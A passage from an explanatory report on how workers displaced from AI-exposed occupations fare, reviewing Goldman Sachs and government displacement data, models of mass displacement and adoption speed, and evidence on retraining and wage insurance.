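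Workers displaced from the affected occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers. When they did, their loss of real earnings was more than 3% larger. Over the ten years after the job loss, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

As an illustration, suppose three people each earn $50,000, and the one who is never displaced gets a real raise of 20% over ten years:

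| | Real growth over ten years | Earnings in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Never displaced | 20% | $60,000 |
| Displaced for another reason | 15% | $57,500 |
| Displaced from an occupation hit by technology | 10% | $55,000 |

Other displaced workers also lose half of the $5,000, and the other half is associated with losing a job in an occupation that technology is shrinking. The overall loss is much smaller than in the Pennsylvania study, where workers still earned 27% less than expected in the fifth year. That study covered only people with at least six years at one employer, who usually have more to lose.

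Mei and Rindels attribute the extra losses mainly to downgrading. Technology had lowered the value of workers' existing skills, so they moved into more routine jobs that used fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. This resembles the German finding that the workers with lasting losses were those whose new jobs did not use their old skills.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings as other workers displaced by technology. It is unclear from Lichtenberg's wording whether each characteristic halves the loss or the figure describes people who have all three. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did better. Mei thinks this is probably because their skills were less specific to one occupation.

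These results give some support to the index, but the support differs by component:

| Component of the index | Evidence from workers displaced by technology |
|---|---|
| Age | Younger workers lost less |
| Local job density | Urban workers lost less |
| Skill transferability | Indirect: people with shorter tenure lost less |
| Savings | No reported result |

Education also predicted smaller losses, although the index doesn't include it. The lack of a result for savings matters most because savings account for much of the link between exposure and adaptive capacity. The study does show that displacement can reduce wealth. People who lost a job between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less of it, largely because they bought homes later. Workers in an occupation with frequent layoffs might therefore have low savings because they have already been laid off several times. Low savings could then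 predict further losses even if more savings would not have prevented them.

These results may not carry over to AI for other reasons too. Goldman selected occupations that had already lost many jobs, whereas employment in the most AI-exposed occupations was still growing slowly in 2026. Nobody in the group born in the 1980s was over 46 by then, so evidence on people displaced near retirement must come from the older group and older technologies.

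### The first workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

In October, Mei followed this with a study of more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, using data from the government's Displaced Workers Survey. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their job. Mei describes these effects as similar in size to those of earlier technologies.

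Compared with other displaced workers, people aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and people under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs in the meantime and was less likely to need a second job alongside the new full-time one.

The one-year figure is the least certain. The latest survey took place in January 2026, so hardly anyone who lost a job in 2025 could be observed a full year later. The estimate must depend on either very few people or a statistical projection. The samples are also small. If the 15,000 job losses were spread evenly over ten years and a quarter came from AI-exposed occupations, fewer than 400 people would have lost such a job in 2025. Mei says it is too early to assess differences by education or geography.

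Most people in Mei's AI-exposed group probably lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. Employers also dismiss accountants and secretaries when sales fall or companies merge. The survey counted 7.4 million displaced workers in 2023–25. If they had come evenly from all occupations, about 1.85 million would have been in the most exposed quarter. The Goldman tally reported by Lichtenberg includes 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI, equal to about 11% of that number, even though the tally covers a longer period. Companies don't announce every cut that AI makes possible, so the true share could be higher.

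A slower return to work could have causes other than AI. If companies hired too many office workers after the pandemic and then stopped, anyone laid off from an office would have trouble finding another job. Comparing them with displaced factory or restaurant workers would show the same delay even if AI played no part. The cause matters less for measuring adaptive capacity than for measuring AI's effects, though, because a laid-off secretary needs another job whether software or a merger eliminated her last one.

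The October study found that the first people displaced from AI-exposed jobs have been slow to return to work, a pattern that preceded lasting earnings losses in the past. It is too early for the study to report how these workers' earnings changed over time, so it can't yet show whether they will have lasting losses.

### Did office workers find new jobs less often?

The government's own figures are a rough check on the index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) focuses on 3.3 million people who had been in their jobs for at least three years when they lost them between 2023 and 2025. By January 2026, 66.1% had a job, 18.3% were unemployed, and 15.7% had stopped looking for work or retired. The reemployment rate differed little between occupational groups but a great deal by age:

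| Group | Reemployment rate |
|---|---|
| Sales and office | 69.2% |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | 67.4% |
| Management and professional | 65.3% |
| Production and transportation | 65.3% |
| Service | 65.2% |
| *Ages 25–54* | 72.9% |
| *Ages 55–64* | 57.3% |
| *Ages 65 and over* | 38.6% |

Managers and professionals have an average adaptive capacity of 0.73, against 0.36 for administrative support workers, but their reemployment rate was 3.9 points lower than that of sales and office workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes this gap as little different from zero. These figures do not clearly support the index as a predictor of reemployment, but they are not strong evidence against it either.

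One problem is that the groups are too broad. Six of the ten vulnerable occupations are in administrative support, and they employ about 5.5 million of its 17.8 million workers, or 31%. If their reemployment rate were 10 points below that of other administrative workers, it would lower the rate for all administrative support by only about 3 points. Adding sales workers, most of whom are not in vulnerable occupations, would dilute the difference further. The group of managers and professionals is just as mixed and includes both nurses and web designers.

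The timing of layoffs can also distort the comparison. Someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another, while someone who lost one in December 2025 had a few weeks. If, in every occupation, 80% of people displaced over a year ago had a job, compared with 60% of those displaced more recently, a group in which a quarter of the job losses were recent would have a reemployment rate of 75%. A group in which three-quarters were recent would have a rate of 65%. That 10-point difference would be due to when the workers lost their jobs, not how adaptable they were.

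A more basic difficulty is that having a job in January 2026 is a poor measure of success. A financial analyst with a year's savings can turn down several offers and may still be unemployed at the time of the survey, while a secretary with no savings may already be working as a cashier. In Chetty's data, people with severance pay stayed unemployed for longer, partly because they could afford to. High savings could therefore protect workers while lowering their reemployment rate, but a simple test of the index would count a lower rate as evidence against it.

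Pay in the new job is a better measure, and the latest survey results are worrying. Among people who had lost a full-time job and found another full-time job, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. These figures exclude people who were still out of work or could find only part-time work. Workers who matched their old pay may also have lost earnings, because colleagues who kept their jobs may have had raises in the meantime.

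Some of the fall from 62% to 49% may have little to do with the quality of the new jobs. The Bureau doesn't mention adjusting for inflation, and pay was rising unusually fast in the years covered by the previous survey. Someone who lost a job in 2021 could more easily match their old pay in dollars by 2024 without being any better off. The published comparison also covers all industries without isolating workers exposed to AI, and more manufacturing workers lost jobs than in the previous survey.

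The age pattern is more convincing. The reemployment rate was almost 16 percentage points lower at ages 55 to 64 than at 25 to 54. Some older people retire by choice, but their lower rate is consistent with both Goldman studies and much of the earlier research. Figures for smaller groups are less reliable. The share of displaced men aged 55 to 64 who had left the labour force fell by 17 points in two years, to 19.6%, and the reemployment rate of Asian workers rose by almost 22 points. Changes that large are probably due in large part to small samples.

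Regional figures are also poorly suited to testing job density. In the Middle Atlantic states, which include New York and New Jersey, about 27% of long-tenured displaced workers were unemployed, compared with about 10% in the Pacific states. Both regions contain large cities and remote towns, and their industries may have been doing very differently, so the gap doesn't show that living near many employers is a disadvantage.

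### How to test the index

None of these studies compares occupations' adaptive capacity scores with what later happened to workers displaced from those occupations. They test some of the components, but an index made of useful components can still be poor if the weights are wrong or the averages mask too much variation among workers.

A proper test would use scores calculated before the workers lost their jobs, so that nobody could adjust the index to fit the results. It would then follow displaced workers for at least five years and compare them with similar people who kept their jobs. The equation from the Pennsylvania study needs only a small addition:

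$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_{ot}+x_{it}\beta+\sum_k(\delta_k+\lambda_k C_o)D^k_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

As before, *y* is earnings and δ is the effect of displacement *k* quarters after the job loss. γ now controls for changes in pay common to everyone who started in occupation *o*. *C* is that occupation's adaptive capacity score. The new coefficient, λ, measures how much smaller the earnings loss is for someone from the highest-ranked occupation than for someone from the lowest.

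Suppose that after five years δ, the change in earnings for a worker who scores 0 on the index, is −20% of former pay, and λ, the amount by which a score of 1 reduces that loss, is 10 percentage points. Secretaries, who score 0.14, would then lose 18.6% of their former pay, and financial analysts, who score 0.99, would lose 10.1%. If λ were positive in the first year but close to zero by the fifth, the index would predict how hard the transition is but not who has lasting losses.

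Because γ removes occupation-wide changes in pay, this equation compares laid-off secretaries with secretaries who kept their jobs. If AI lowers the pay of both groups, the estimate leaves out the loss they share. Researchers should repeat the test with a comparison group from less exposed occupations. They should also estimate λ separately for highly exposed and less exposed occupations, because a score that predicts losses after ordinary layoffs may not predict them when AI has reduced demand for the skills on which the score is based.

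The index should also predict losses better than simpler rules do. In Sweden, simply picking the oldest workers achieved most of what a complex model did in finding the 5% with the largest losses. If age and education predict earnings losses as well as the full index does, there is little reason to use the index to predict them. Researchers could enter the four components into the equation separately to see which ones matter and to produce the kind of evidence-based weights that Papanikolaou recommends. In a separate test, they should use spending or missed bills as the outcome, since savings ought to matter most there. They would also need to know whether people had lost jobs before, so that they don't mistake the effects of earlier layoffs for the effects of low savings.

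The Displaced Workers Survey is too small to test most of these measures. Vulnerable occupations employ about 4% of American workers. If the same share of Goldman's 15,000 displaced workers came from those occupations, spread evenly over the decade, each three-year period would include about 185 of them. At a reemployment rate of 60%, the margin of error for that group would be about 7 percentage points either way, before accounting for the survey's design. Only about five of the 185 would be payroll clerks. The survey also records each person's situation only once, so it can't show whether a pay cut lasted.

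Linked records are more promising. Researchers could use Social Security earnings data, as Kogan and colleagues did, to follow people displaced from occupations with high scores and from those with low scores. Since everyone in an occupation has the same score, the test would need many occupations as well as many workers.

Even an index that passed this test could be poor at predicting what happens to individuals. Suppose average losses vary between occupations with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while losses vary between people in the same occupation with a standard deviation of 30. The share of all variation that occupation could explain is

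$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+30^2}\approx 0.03$$

An index that ranked occupations perfectly would explain only 3% of the differences between people's losses. But if the occupational averages followed a bell curve, average losses would be about 13 points larger in the worst quarter of occupations than in the best, which is enough to make the ranking useful for monitoring.

People who lose a job in late 2026 won't have five years of later earnings to study until the end of 2031. Researchers could get an earlier answer by rebuilding the index from data collected before the 2008 recession and checking it against the later earnings of people who lost jobs in that recession. They could then do the same for occupations that earlier office technology shrank, such as travel agents and data entry workers. Those workers' losses may be a better guide to what displaced clerks face now.

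## What happens when many workers are displaced at once?

Most of the evidence behind the adaptive capacity index comes from workers who lost a job while most people with similar skills kept theirs. A claims processor laid off under those conditions can apply to payroll departments that are hiring as usual. If AI displaced thousands of claims processors in the same year, they would compete with each other for the same openings.

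Suppose a city has 100 openings a month in jobs that suit claims processors. Twenty laid-off processors could all find work within weeks. If 2,000 were laid off at once, hiring them all would take 20 months even if they filled every opening, and employers with 20 applicants for each job could offer less pay. The index gives the processors the same score in both cases. It also wouldn't reflect a shortage of training places, or a fall in the value of clerical skills in every job that uses them. Lichtenberg reports that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs tend to move into other exposed jobs, so some could face the same problem twice.

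### What recessions show about crowding

The best evidence on mass displacement comes from recessions, which put many people out of work at once. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost jobs in mass layoffs. Those displaced when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their former earnings over the next 20 years, after discounting at 5% a year. Those displaced when it was above 8% lost an average of 2.8 years. For someone who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000.

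*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* attributes the extra cost to employers in skilled occupations raising their hiring standards during recessions. A surplus of office workers could make employers choosier in the same way, even in a growing economy. But spending falls across most of the economy in a recession, whereas AI could raise output while displacing people. The doubled loss therefore suggests that losing a job could be worse when many others lose theirs at the same time, but it is a poor estimate of the losses AI would cause.

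### A queue for new work

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models the problem directly. He holds the eventual amount of automation fixed and asks what happens if it arrives faster. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa\,a\,(1-a)$$

Here *a* is the share of the eventual automation that firms have already adopted, and κ is the speed of adoption. Adoption starts slowly, is fastest at the halfway point, and slows again as fewer firms are left to adopt. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of all work and that firms have adopted a tenth of that automation so far. The other nine-tenths displaces 31.5% of the workforce, regardless of how fast firms adopt it.

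He compares a slower path (κ = 0.3), in which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90%, with a faster one (κ = 1), in which it takes 4.4 years. Displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slower path and 8.75% on the faster one. In a workforce of 160 million, roughly the size of America's, those peaks equal 4.2 million and 14 million people a year.

Displaced workers then need instructors, training places, credentials or counselling, which are all in limited supply. If *U* people are waiting and the system can return at most *Z* people to work each year, each person completes the process at a yearly rate of

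$$r = \frac{Z}{U}\left(1-e^{-\rho_0 U/Z}\right)$$

where ρ₀ is the rate when there is no congestion. Suppose that *Z* is 1 million a year and ρ₀ is 1 a year:

| People waiting | People who return to work each year | Rate per person | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.39 million | 0.79 | 1.3 years |
| 3 million | 0.95 million | 0.32 | 3.2 years |

The waits are calculated as if the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up. The second queue is six times as long, but only 2.4 times as many people get through it each year. Adding one person to it would raise the number who get through by only about 0.05 a year, so most of her own 0.32 would be taken from others in the queue.

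### Waiting or giving up

In the model, people queuing for jobs occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force with some support, such as disability insurance or early retirement. They take it if it is worth more to them than staying. Staying is worth less when the queue is long or when the jobs at the end of it pay less.

Pay falls because everyone who gets through the queue enters the same group of jobs, which employ 65% of the workforce at the start. On the slower path, about another 29% eventually join them. With Levy Yeyati's main assumption about employers' demand for labour, this would lower the wage to

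$$\left(\frac{0.65}{0.65+0.29}\right)^{1/1.5}\approx 0.78$$

of its original level. The 22% pay cut would also affect people who had worked in those jobs all along. The model assumes that automation elsewhere does not directly increase demand for workers in these jobs, which is pessimistic if AI makes people richer and they spend more on, say, care or home repairs.

The yearly rate at which people leave the labour force is

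$$\mu = \frac{\chi}{1+e^{-(\gamma-\lambda V)}}$$

χ is how often chances to leave come up, about 0.29 a year. *V* is the value of staying, where 1 means that waiting is as good as having a new job at once at the original wage. γ and λ determine when people start to leave and how suddenly. With the paper's values of 43.78 and 59.11, a fall in *V* from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the exit rate from about 1% to 27% a year. A moderate worsening of prospects can therefore drive out a large number of people.

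On the slower path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. Levy Yeyati chose the model's parameters γ and λ to match the share he found in the government's January 2024 survey of displaced workers. With those values, the share in the model rises to 26% on the faster path. In a workforce of 160 million, lasting exits would rise from about 4 million people to 13 million.

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward, so it could still be worthwhile overall. Output breaks even only if the remaining rise in labour productivity is at least 12.0% by the time adoption is complete. About two-thirds of that makes up for the work of people who leave, and the rest for time spent waiting. The threshold falls to 7.2% if time outside work is valued at 58% of the lost earnings, a figure from an experiment with American job applicants. In both thresholds, a dollar lost by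 a displaced clerk counts the same as a dollar gained by anyone else, so faster adoption could meet either one and still leave displaced workers much worse off.

Firms have little reason to take the queue into account. At the peak of the slower path, displacing one more worker costs that worker 1.22 years of average earnings and others in the queue 1.29 years. Displacing a worker five years later costs others only 0.46 years. Even a firm that fully compensated its own staff might automate during the peak, even if waiting would be better overall.

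### How much depends on the assumptions?

Nobody has measured how many displaced workers the economy can return to work each year. Levy Yeyati therefore reports results for a range of capacities:

| Capacity, as a share of the workforce per year | Productivity gain needed, counting the value of time outside work | Gain needed, counting output only |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (main case) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
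| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again at very low capacity because many displaced workers leave even on the slower path. With a capacity of 1.31%, 24% leave on the slower path and 45% on the faster one. As capacity shrinks, more people leave at any speed, so speeding up adds less damage.

The main case sets capacity equal to peak displacement on the slower path, or about 4.2 million workers a year. The main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, less than 1% of that number, so nearly all the assumed capacity must come from other sources, such as colleges, employers' own training and ordinary hiring. Their capacity may not be fixed, since employers can train more people when good applicants are plentiful. If capacity grows by 5% a year, the 7.2% threshold falls only to 6.5%, but that growth adds just a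 quarter to capacity over a 4.4-year transition. The total amount of automation matters more. If AI eventually takes over 25% of work instead of 35%, the threshold falls to 3.8%, and at 45% it rises to 9.9%.

The model also treats displaced workers as alike, but in the survey data behind it, 4% of those aged 20 to 34 left the labour force, compared with 6% of those aged 35 to 54 and 18% of those aged 55 to 67. At those rates, nearly half of the people who leave are 55 or over and have fewer years of work to lose. On the paper's figures for earnings and remaining careers, the average exit would cost about 11 years of average pay, compared with 13.4 if leavers had the same age mix as all displaced workers. If the number of exits stayed the same, the output threshold would fall from 12.0% to roughly 10.5%, which weakens the result but does not overturn it.

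A bigger omission is that nobody in the model has savings or can take a worse job. A secretary with two months' savings can't wait three years for a training place. She would more likely become a cashier and stay in the labour force at permanently lower pay. The 26% figure could therefore overstate exit from the labour force while omitting much of what displaced workers would lose.

### Workers who cannot borrow

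Beraja and Zorzi (2024) centre their model in *Inefficient Automation* on the shortage of money. They argue that automation can be too fast even by a standard that gives no weight to equality.

In their model, automation lowers pay in the affected occupation. Workers occasionally get the chance to move to another occupation. Those who move may first spend time unemployed or retraining, and they are 18% less productive in the new occupation because some of their skills don't carry over. Their income falls sharply and then partly recovers. They would like to borrow against their later income, but no one will lend to them. Firms decide how much to automate by comparing present and future profits at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly these workers need money now.

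In this invented example, delaying automation would raise a displaced worker's income by $5,000 now and lower it by $6,000 in five years, because the economy would be less productive. At an interest rate of 2%, the later loss is worth $5,434 today, so the delay looks like a mistake:

$$5{,}000-\frac{6{,}000}{1.02^5}\approx -434 \qquad\qquad 5{,}000-\frac{6{,}000}{1.15^5}\approx 2{,}017$$

The second calculation is for a worker so short of cash that she would pay 15% interest on a loan if she could get one. The delay is worth about $2,000 to her, but she has no way to pay the firm to wait, so it goes ahead.

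Beraja and Zorzi fitted a fuller version of the model to the decline of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The best policy they found was a tax on investment in automation that started at about 5%, rose to between 6% and 7% over ten years, and fell to zero by about year 25. With the tax, automation took 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gained the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lost 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, which left an overall gain of 0.20%.

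That gain is small, and the estimate in the working paper was twenty times as large, at 4% (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022). The case for a tax depends on the size of the gain, but the argument that firms ignore displaced workers' need for cash does not. A government that could get enough money to displaced workers when they needed it wouldn't have to slow automation for this reason. In the published model, giving displaced workers the same benefit as the tax would take wage supplements worth about $20,000 per worker.

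How well the case for slowing automation applies to AI depends on which workers AI displaces. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI for language tends to affect skilled, higher-paid people, who can borrow more easily. That is true of financial analysts, who have plenty of savings, but less so of secretaries and general office clerks. Beraja and Zorzi also found larger gains from slowing automation when the pay gap between occupations widened faster than it had since 1980, so rapid adoption of AI would strengthen the case.

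### When growing occupations need different skills

Time and money help displaced workers only if those workers can learn to do the jobs that are growing. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) used census data on American men to compare two periods. After 1900, new manufacturing technology, such as electricity and assembly lines, increased demand for factory workers. After 1980, information technology increased demand for workers such as scientists and managers.

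| | After 1900 | After 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the favoured occupations | Rose within two decades | Rose only after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Rose little | Rose quickly in the 1980s |
| Men aged 30–64 | Moved in | Did not measurably move in |
| Extra response of men aged 16–29 | 21% larger | 124% larger |

After 1980, pay in these occupations rose first, and employment followed years later as young people entered them. Employers evidently wanted more workers but couldn't get them from other occupations. If firms had simply been slow to adopt computers, pay would have risen slowly too.

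Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. The occupations that gained from computers had a mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks that differed more from the rest of the economy's. Where this gap was especially large, demand from new technology raised pay more and barely raised employment. This evidence is weaker than the age pattern because it uses only three kinds of task and, for lack of older data, applies late-twentieth-century descriptions to jobs from 1900. Still, the explanation fits the earlier German findings on how skills carry over between similar jobs. In Adão and colleagues' model, making it much easier for existing workers to switch reduces the welfare lost to slow adjustment by a third.

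The jobs likely to grow alongside AI don't look like a good match for displaced office workers. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), the analyst Evan Tylenda expects demand for fast-food workers, cleaners and home health aides, as well as for electricians, engineers and power-line workers. A payroll clerk could soon start a job like cleaning or fast-food work, probably for less money, but would need long training for a job like electrician or engineer.

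AI could also make some occupations easier to enter. On a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson gave the example of taxi drivers, whose most expert skill was knowing the streets. When satellite navigation took over that skill, many more people could drive for a living, but wages fell. If AI does the same to other work, transferability scores based on today's skills will understate how easily workers can move into those jobs, but the jobs will also pay less than they do now.

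### Will the layoffs wait for a recession?

Layoffs may come in bursts even if AI spreads steadily. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that technology has displaced many more workers in downturns than in good times, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. One explanation is that firms use recessions to restructure.

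In the 25 occupations that earlier technologies hit hardest, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Any occupation loses jobs in a recession, so a fall in employment doesn't by itself show that automation sped up. But a one-point rise in unemployment corresponds to roughly 1% of jobs across the economy, so these occupations did much worse than average.

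Workers who lose their jobs to technology fare worse if it happens in a recession. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman's April study found that a recession added about three weeks to the extra time they spent unemployed compared with other displaced workers, and five percentage points to their risk of leaving the labour force.

The timing of layoffs could therefore matter as much as their number. Suppose displaced workers lose 1.4 years of earnings if they are laid off when unemployment is low and 2.8 years if it is high, as in Davis and von Wachter's two groups. If a fifth of layoffs happen when unemployment is high, the average loss is 1.68 years. If four-fifths do, it is 2.52 years, or 50% more, with the same number of layoffs.

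Briggs estimates that the transition to AI could displace up to 9% of American workers. 赵 reports that in Goldman's historical data, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology displaced 0.5% to 0.6% of workers and lowered hiring by 0.2 points. Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15%, which gives up to 9% of workers displaced and another 3% of employment lost through slower hiring. In August 2025, Goldman estimated 6% to 7% using the same productivity forecast, so the figure is sensitive to method. The figure also depends on AI displacing as many people per unit of productivity as earlier technologies did.

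A productivity gain of 15% would exceed both of Levy Yeyati's main thresholds if none of it had happened yet and the figure excluded the cost of the technology. The expected displacement, 9% of workers, is also much smaller than in his model. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to 0.9% a year, well below the 2.6% a year that the labor market can absorb in his main case. By his formula, the average wait for a new job would rise only from about ten months to twelve. If a recession squeezed the same layoffs into three years, displacement would reach 3% a year, and the queue for jobs would keep growing throughout unless people gave up looking. The labor market would probably also absorb fewer workers, because employers hire less in recessions.

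There was no sign of such a recession in late 2026. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record, and Goldman forecast economic growth of 2.4% for 2027. Lichtenberg reports that the bank expects AI displacement to have a larger effect after 2027.

### Could new jobs absorb the displaced?

Briggs doesn't expect permanent mass unemployment. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, he said that the American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. Creating jobs 5% faster would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over a decade, which is as many as he expects AI to displace. Technology has long created new work, and Goldman Sachs estimates that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

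Goldman forecast in March that AI would raise unemployment by only 0.6 percentage points if adoption takes ten years, but by much more if adoption comes early in that period. Even in Goldman's combined downside case, the increase peaks at about 2.4 points, or roughly four million people, according to AEI, an American think tank. Thompson expects firms to take much longer to adopt AI than AI takes to improve, because they have to connect it to the right information and make it profitable. He compares AI to a rising tide that workers can see coming, rather than a wave that hits them without warning.

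Lower costs can also lead firms to expand. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, and most dismissed workers found another job. When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because they hired AI instead of people and had no cost savings to fund growth. These results are not a forecast for a real economy, but they show why the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

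The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, also on the podcast, answered that no economic law ensures that job creation keeps up with job destruction. By his account, job creation exceeded job destruction in the 1950s and 1960s but has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s. He expects AI to cause net job losses below 2% to 4% within five years, and larger losses later if developers keep focusing on replacing workers.

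Neither side's forecast shows what would happen to the displaced workers. Fifteen million new jobs could bring unemployment back to 4% without going to the 15 million people who lost the old ones. After 1980, young people filled most of the new jobs in computer-intensive occupations. Acemoglu notes that over the same decades, men without a college degree became considerably less likely to have a job, and their wages stagnated or fell.

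## Can adaptive capacity be raised?

Governments can't change a displaced clerk's age, but they can pay for her training, top up her wages if her next job pays less, or give her more money to live on while she looks for work. Wage top-ups have some of the best evidence behind them, although governments have spent far more on training.

### Retraining people from exposed jobs

The most direct evidence on retraining comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). It uses records of 1.67 million spells of training from 2012 to 2023 under the main US workforce programme, WIOA (named after the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act), and its predecessor. WIOA pays the full cost of occupational courses, from nursing degrees to data analysis. About 57% of participants were in a scheme that prioritises people on low incomes or public benefits, and 35% were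 in one for people who had lost a job or were about to.

The comparison group came from 29 million people who got help with their job search but no training. The researchers matched each trainee with one person who had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. Among the people who met those conditions, an algorithm picked the one at the shortest distance from the trainee:

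$$d_{ij}=\sqrt{(X_i-X_j)'\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(X_i-X_j)}$$

*X* lists characteristics such as age, sex, education and location for trainee *i* and candidate *j*. Σ records how these characteristics vary, individually and together, which keeps characteristics measured in large units from dominating the match. The researchers didn't match on past earnings, but the two groups had earned about the same before the programme, which makes the comparison more credible.

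An occupation counted as highly exposed if it scored above the median on a 2017 measure of how well machine learning suits its tasks. That is a looser standard than Manning and Aguirre's top quarter. The table shows how much more trainees earned than their matches in the three quarters after the programme, in 2010 dollars:

| Trainees | Gain per quarter |
|---|---|
| From less exposed jobs | about $1,960 |
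| From highly exposed jobs | $1,470 |
| Training for a highly exposed job | $1,039 |

(The first figure follows from the 25% gap the researchers report.) For people from highly exposed jobs, the gain was about 14% of former pay.

Exposed workers who trained for another exposed job gained $1,039, 29% less than the $1,470 average for all exposed workers. That average includes them, so the gap between them and the rest may be larger. If they made up half of the exposed workers, the other half would have gained about $1,900, and the gap would be 45%. People also chose their own courses, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each type of training.

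Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them earn more by moving to more exposed work. They rank occupations with an index that multiplies two changes, both measured relative to the matched workers:

$$\Delta\,\text{exposure}\times M(\Delta\log\text{earnings}),\qquad 0\le M\le 1$$

*M* rescales the earnings gain so that it is never negative, which means only a move to work more exposed to AI can raise an occupation's score. A move to less exposed work lowers the score, however well the new job pays. Legal occupations rank first of 23 groups, partly because paralegals become insurance claims clerks. Office and administrative support, where customer service representatives become truck drivers and movers, ranks 22nd. A displaced worker might reasonably prefer truck driving, since AI may soon do much of a claims clerk's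 job. The index measures whether people can move into more exposed work, so a high score doesn't show that they can recover from a layoff.

In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for people from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute it mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations. But employers were short of staff for much of that period, and the original paper suggests that a training certificate counts for more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. Hiring was weak in late 2026, so new trainees may not do as well.

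The study has other limits. Only 22% of training spells had usable occupation codes. The main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter studied, although relaxing this rule hardly changed the results. Three quarters is also a short follow-up for a loss that can last decades. People who sign up for a course may also be more determined than those who don't, which government records would not show.

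A second study of the same programme is much less encouraging. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) covers 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that WIOA rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many went back to their old field. Their wages often rose, but people tend to seek help after an unusually bad spell, so some would have recovered anyway.

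The matched comparison in the first study should remove most of that natural recovery. The 23 million records must include many people who never took a course, since there were only 1.67 million spells of training over a longer period. The two studies' findings may conflict less than they seem to. In the first version of Hyman and colleagues' paper, most trainees ended up in jobs at least as exposed as their old ones, so a minority who moved to less exposed work could account for much of the gain. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, apprenticeships had the strongest association with success, though apprentices have already persuaded an employer to take them on.

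### Does training pay off over a longer period?

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme, has a longer record. From 1962 to 2022, it offered training and extended benefits to Americans who lost jobs because of imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a review by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, describes two evaluations with opposite results.

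A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department compared participants with other unemployed people. After four years, participants had almost caught up in pay and employment, but they had not made up for the time they spent in training. The evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study used the fact that some government investigators approved far more petitions than others. Groups of workers were assigned to investigators largely by chance, so those with lenient and strict investigators should otherwise have been similar. He found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 in pay while they studied. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short.

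Hyman's comparison is better, because people who choose to join a programme can differ from those who don't. The 2012 evaluation also took place around the Great Recession, and four years may be too short to see the benefit of a long course.

Some of the best experimental evidence concerns sector-based training, which prepares people for jobs that employers in a particular industry are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed American randomised trials in 2022 and found earnings gains of very roughly 10% to 40%. The gains came largely from participants getting into better-paid occupations, not just from more of them finding work. However, these programmes screen their applicants and the trials mostly enrolled people on low wages, so the results don't show what the same courses would do for a typical 55-year-old secretary. Some of the most successful courses led to entry-level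 IT jobs, which AI could make scarcer.

### Topping up lower pay

Wage insurance pays a displaced worker part of the difference between the old wage and a lower new one. From 2009, the trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over as an alternative to training. With an old annual wage *w*₀ and a new one *w*, the yearly payment was

$$\text{payment}=0.5\times(w_0-w)\quad\text{if } w<w_0 \text{ and } w\le \$50{,}000$$

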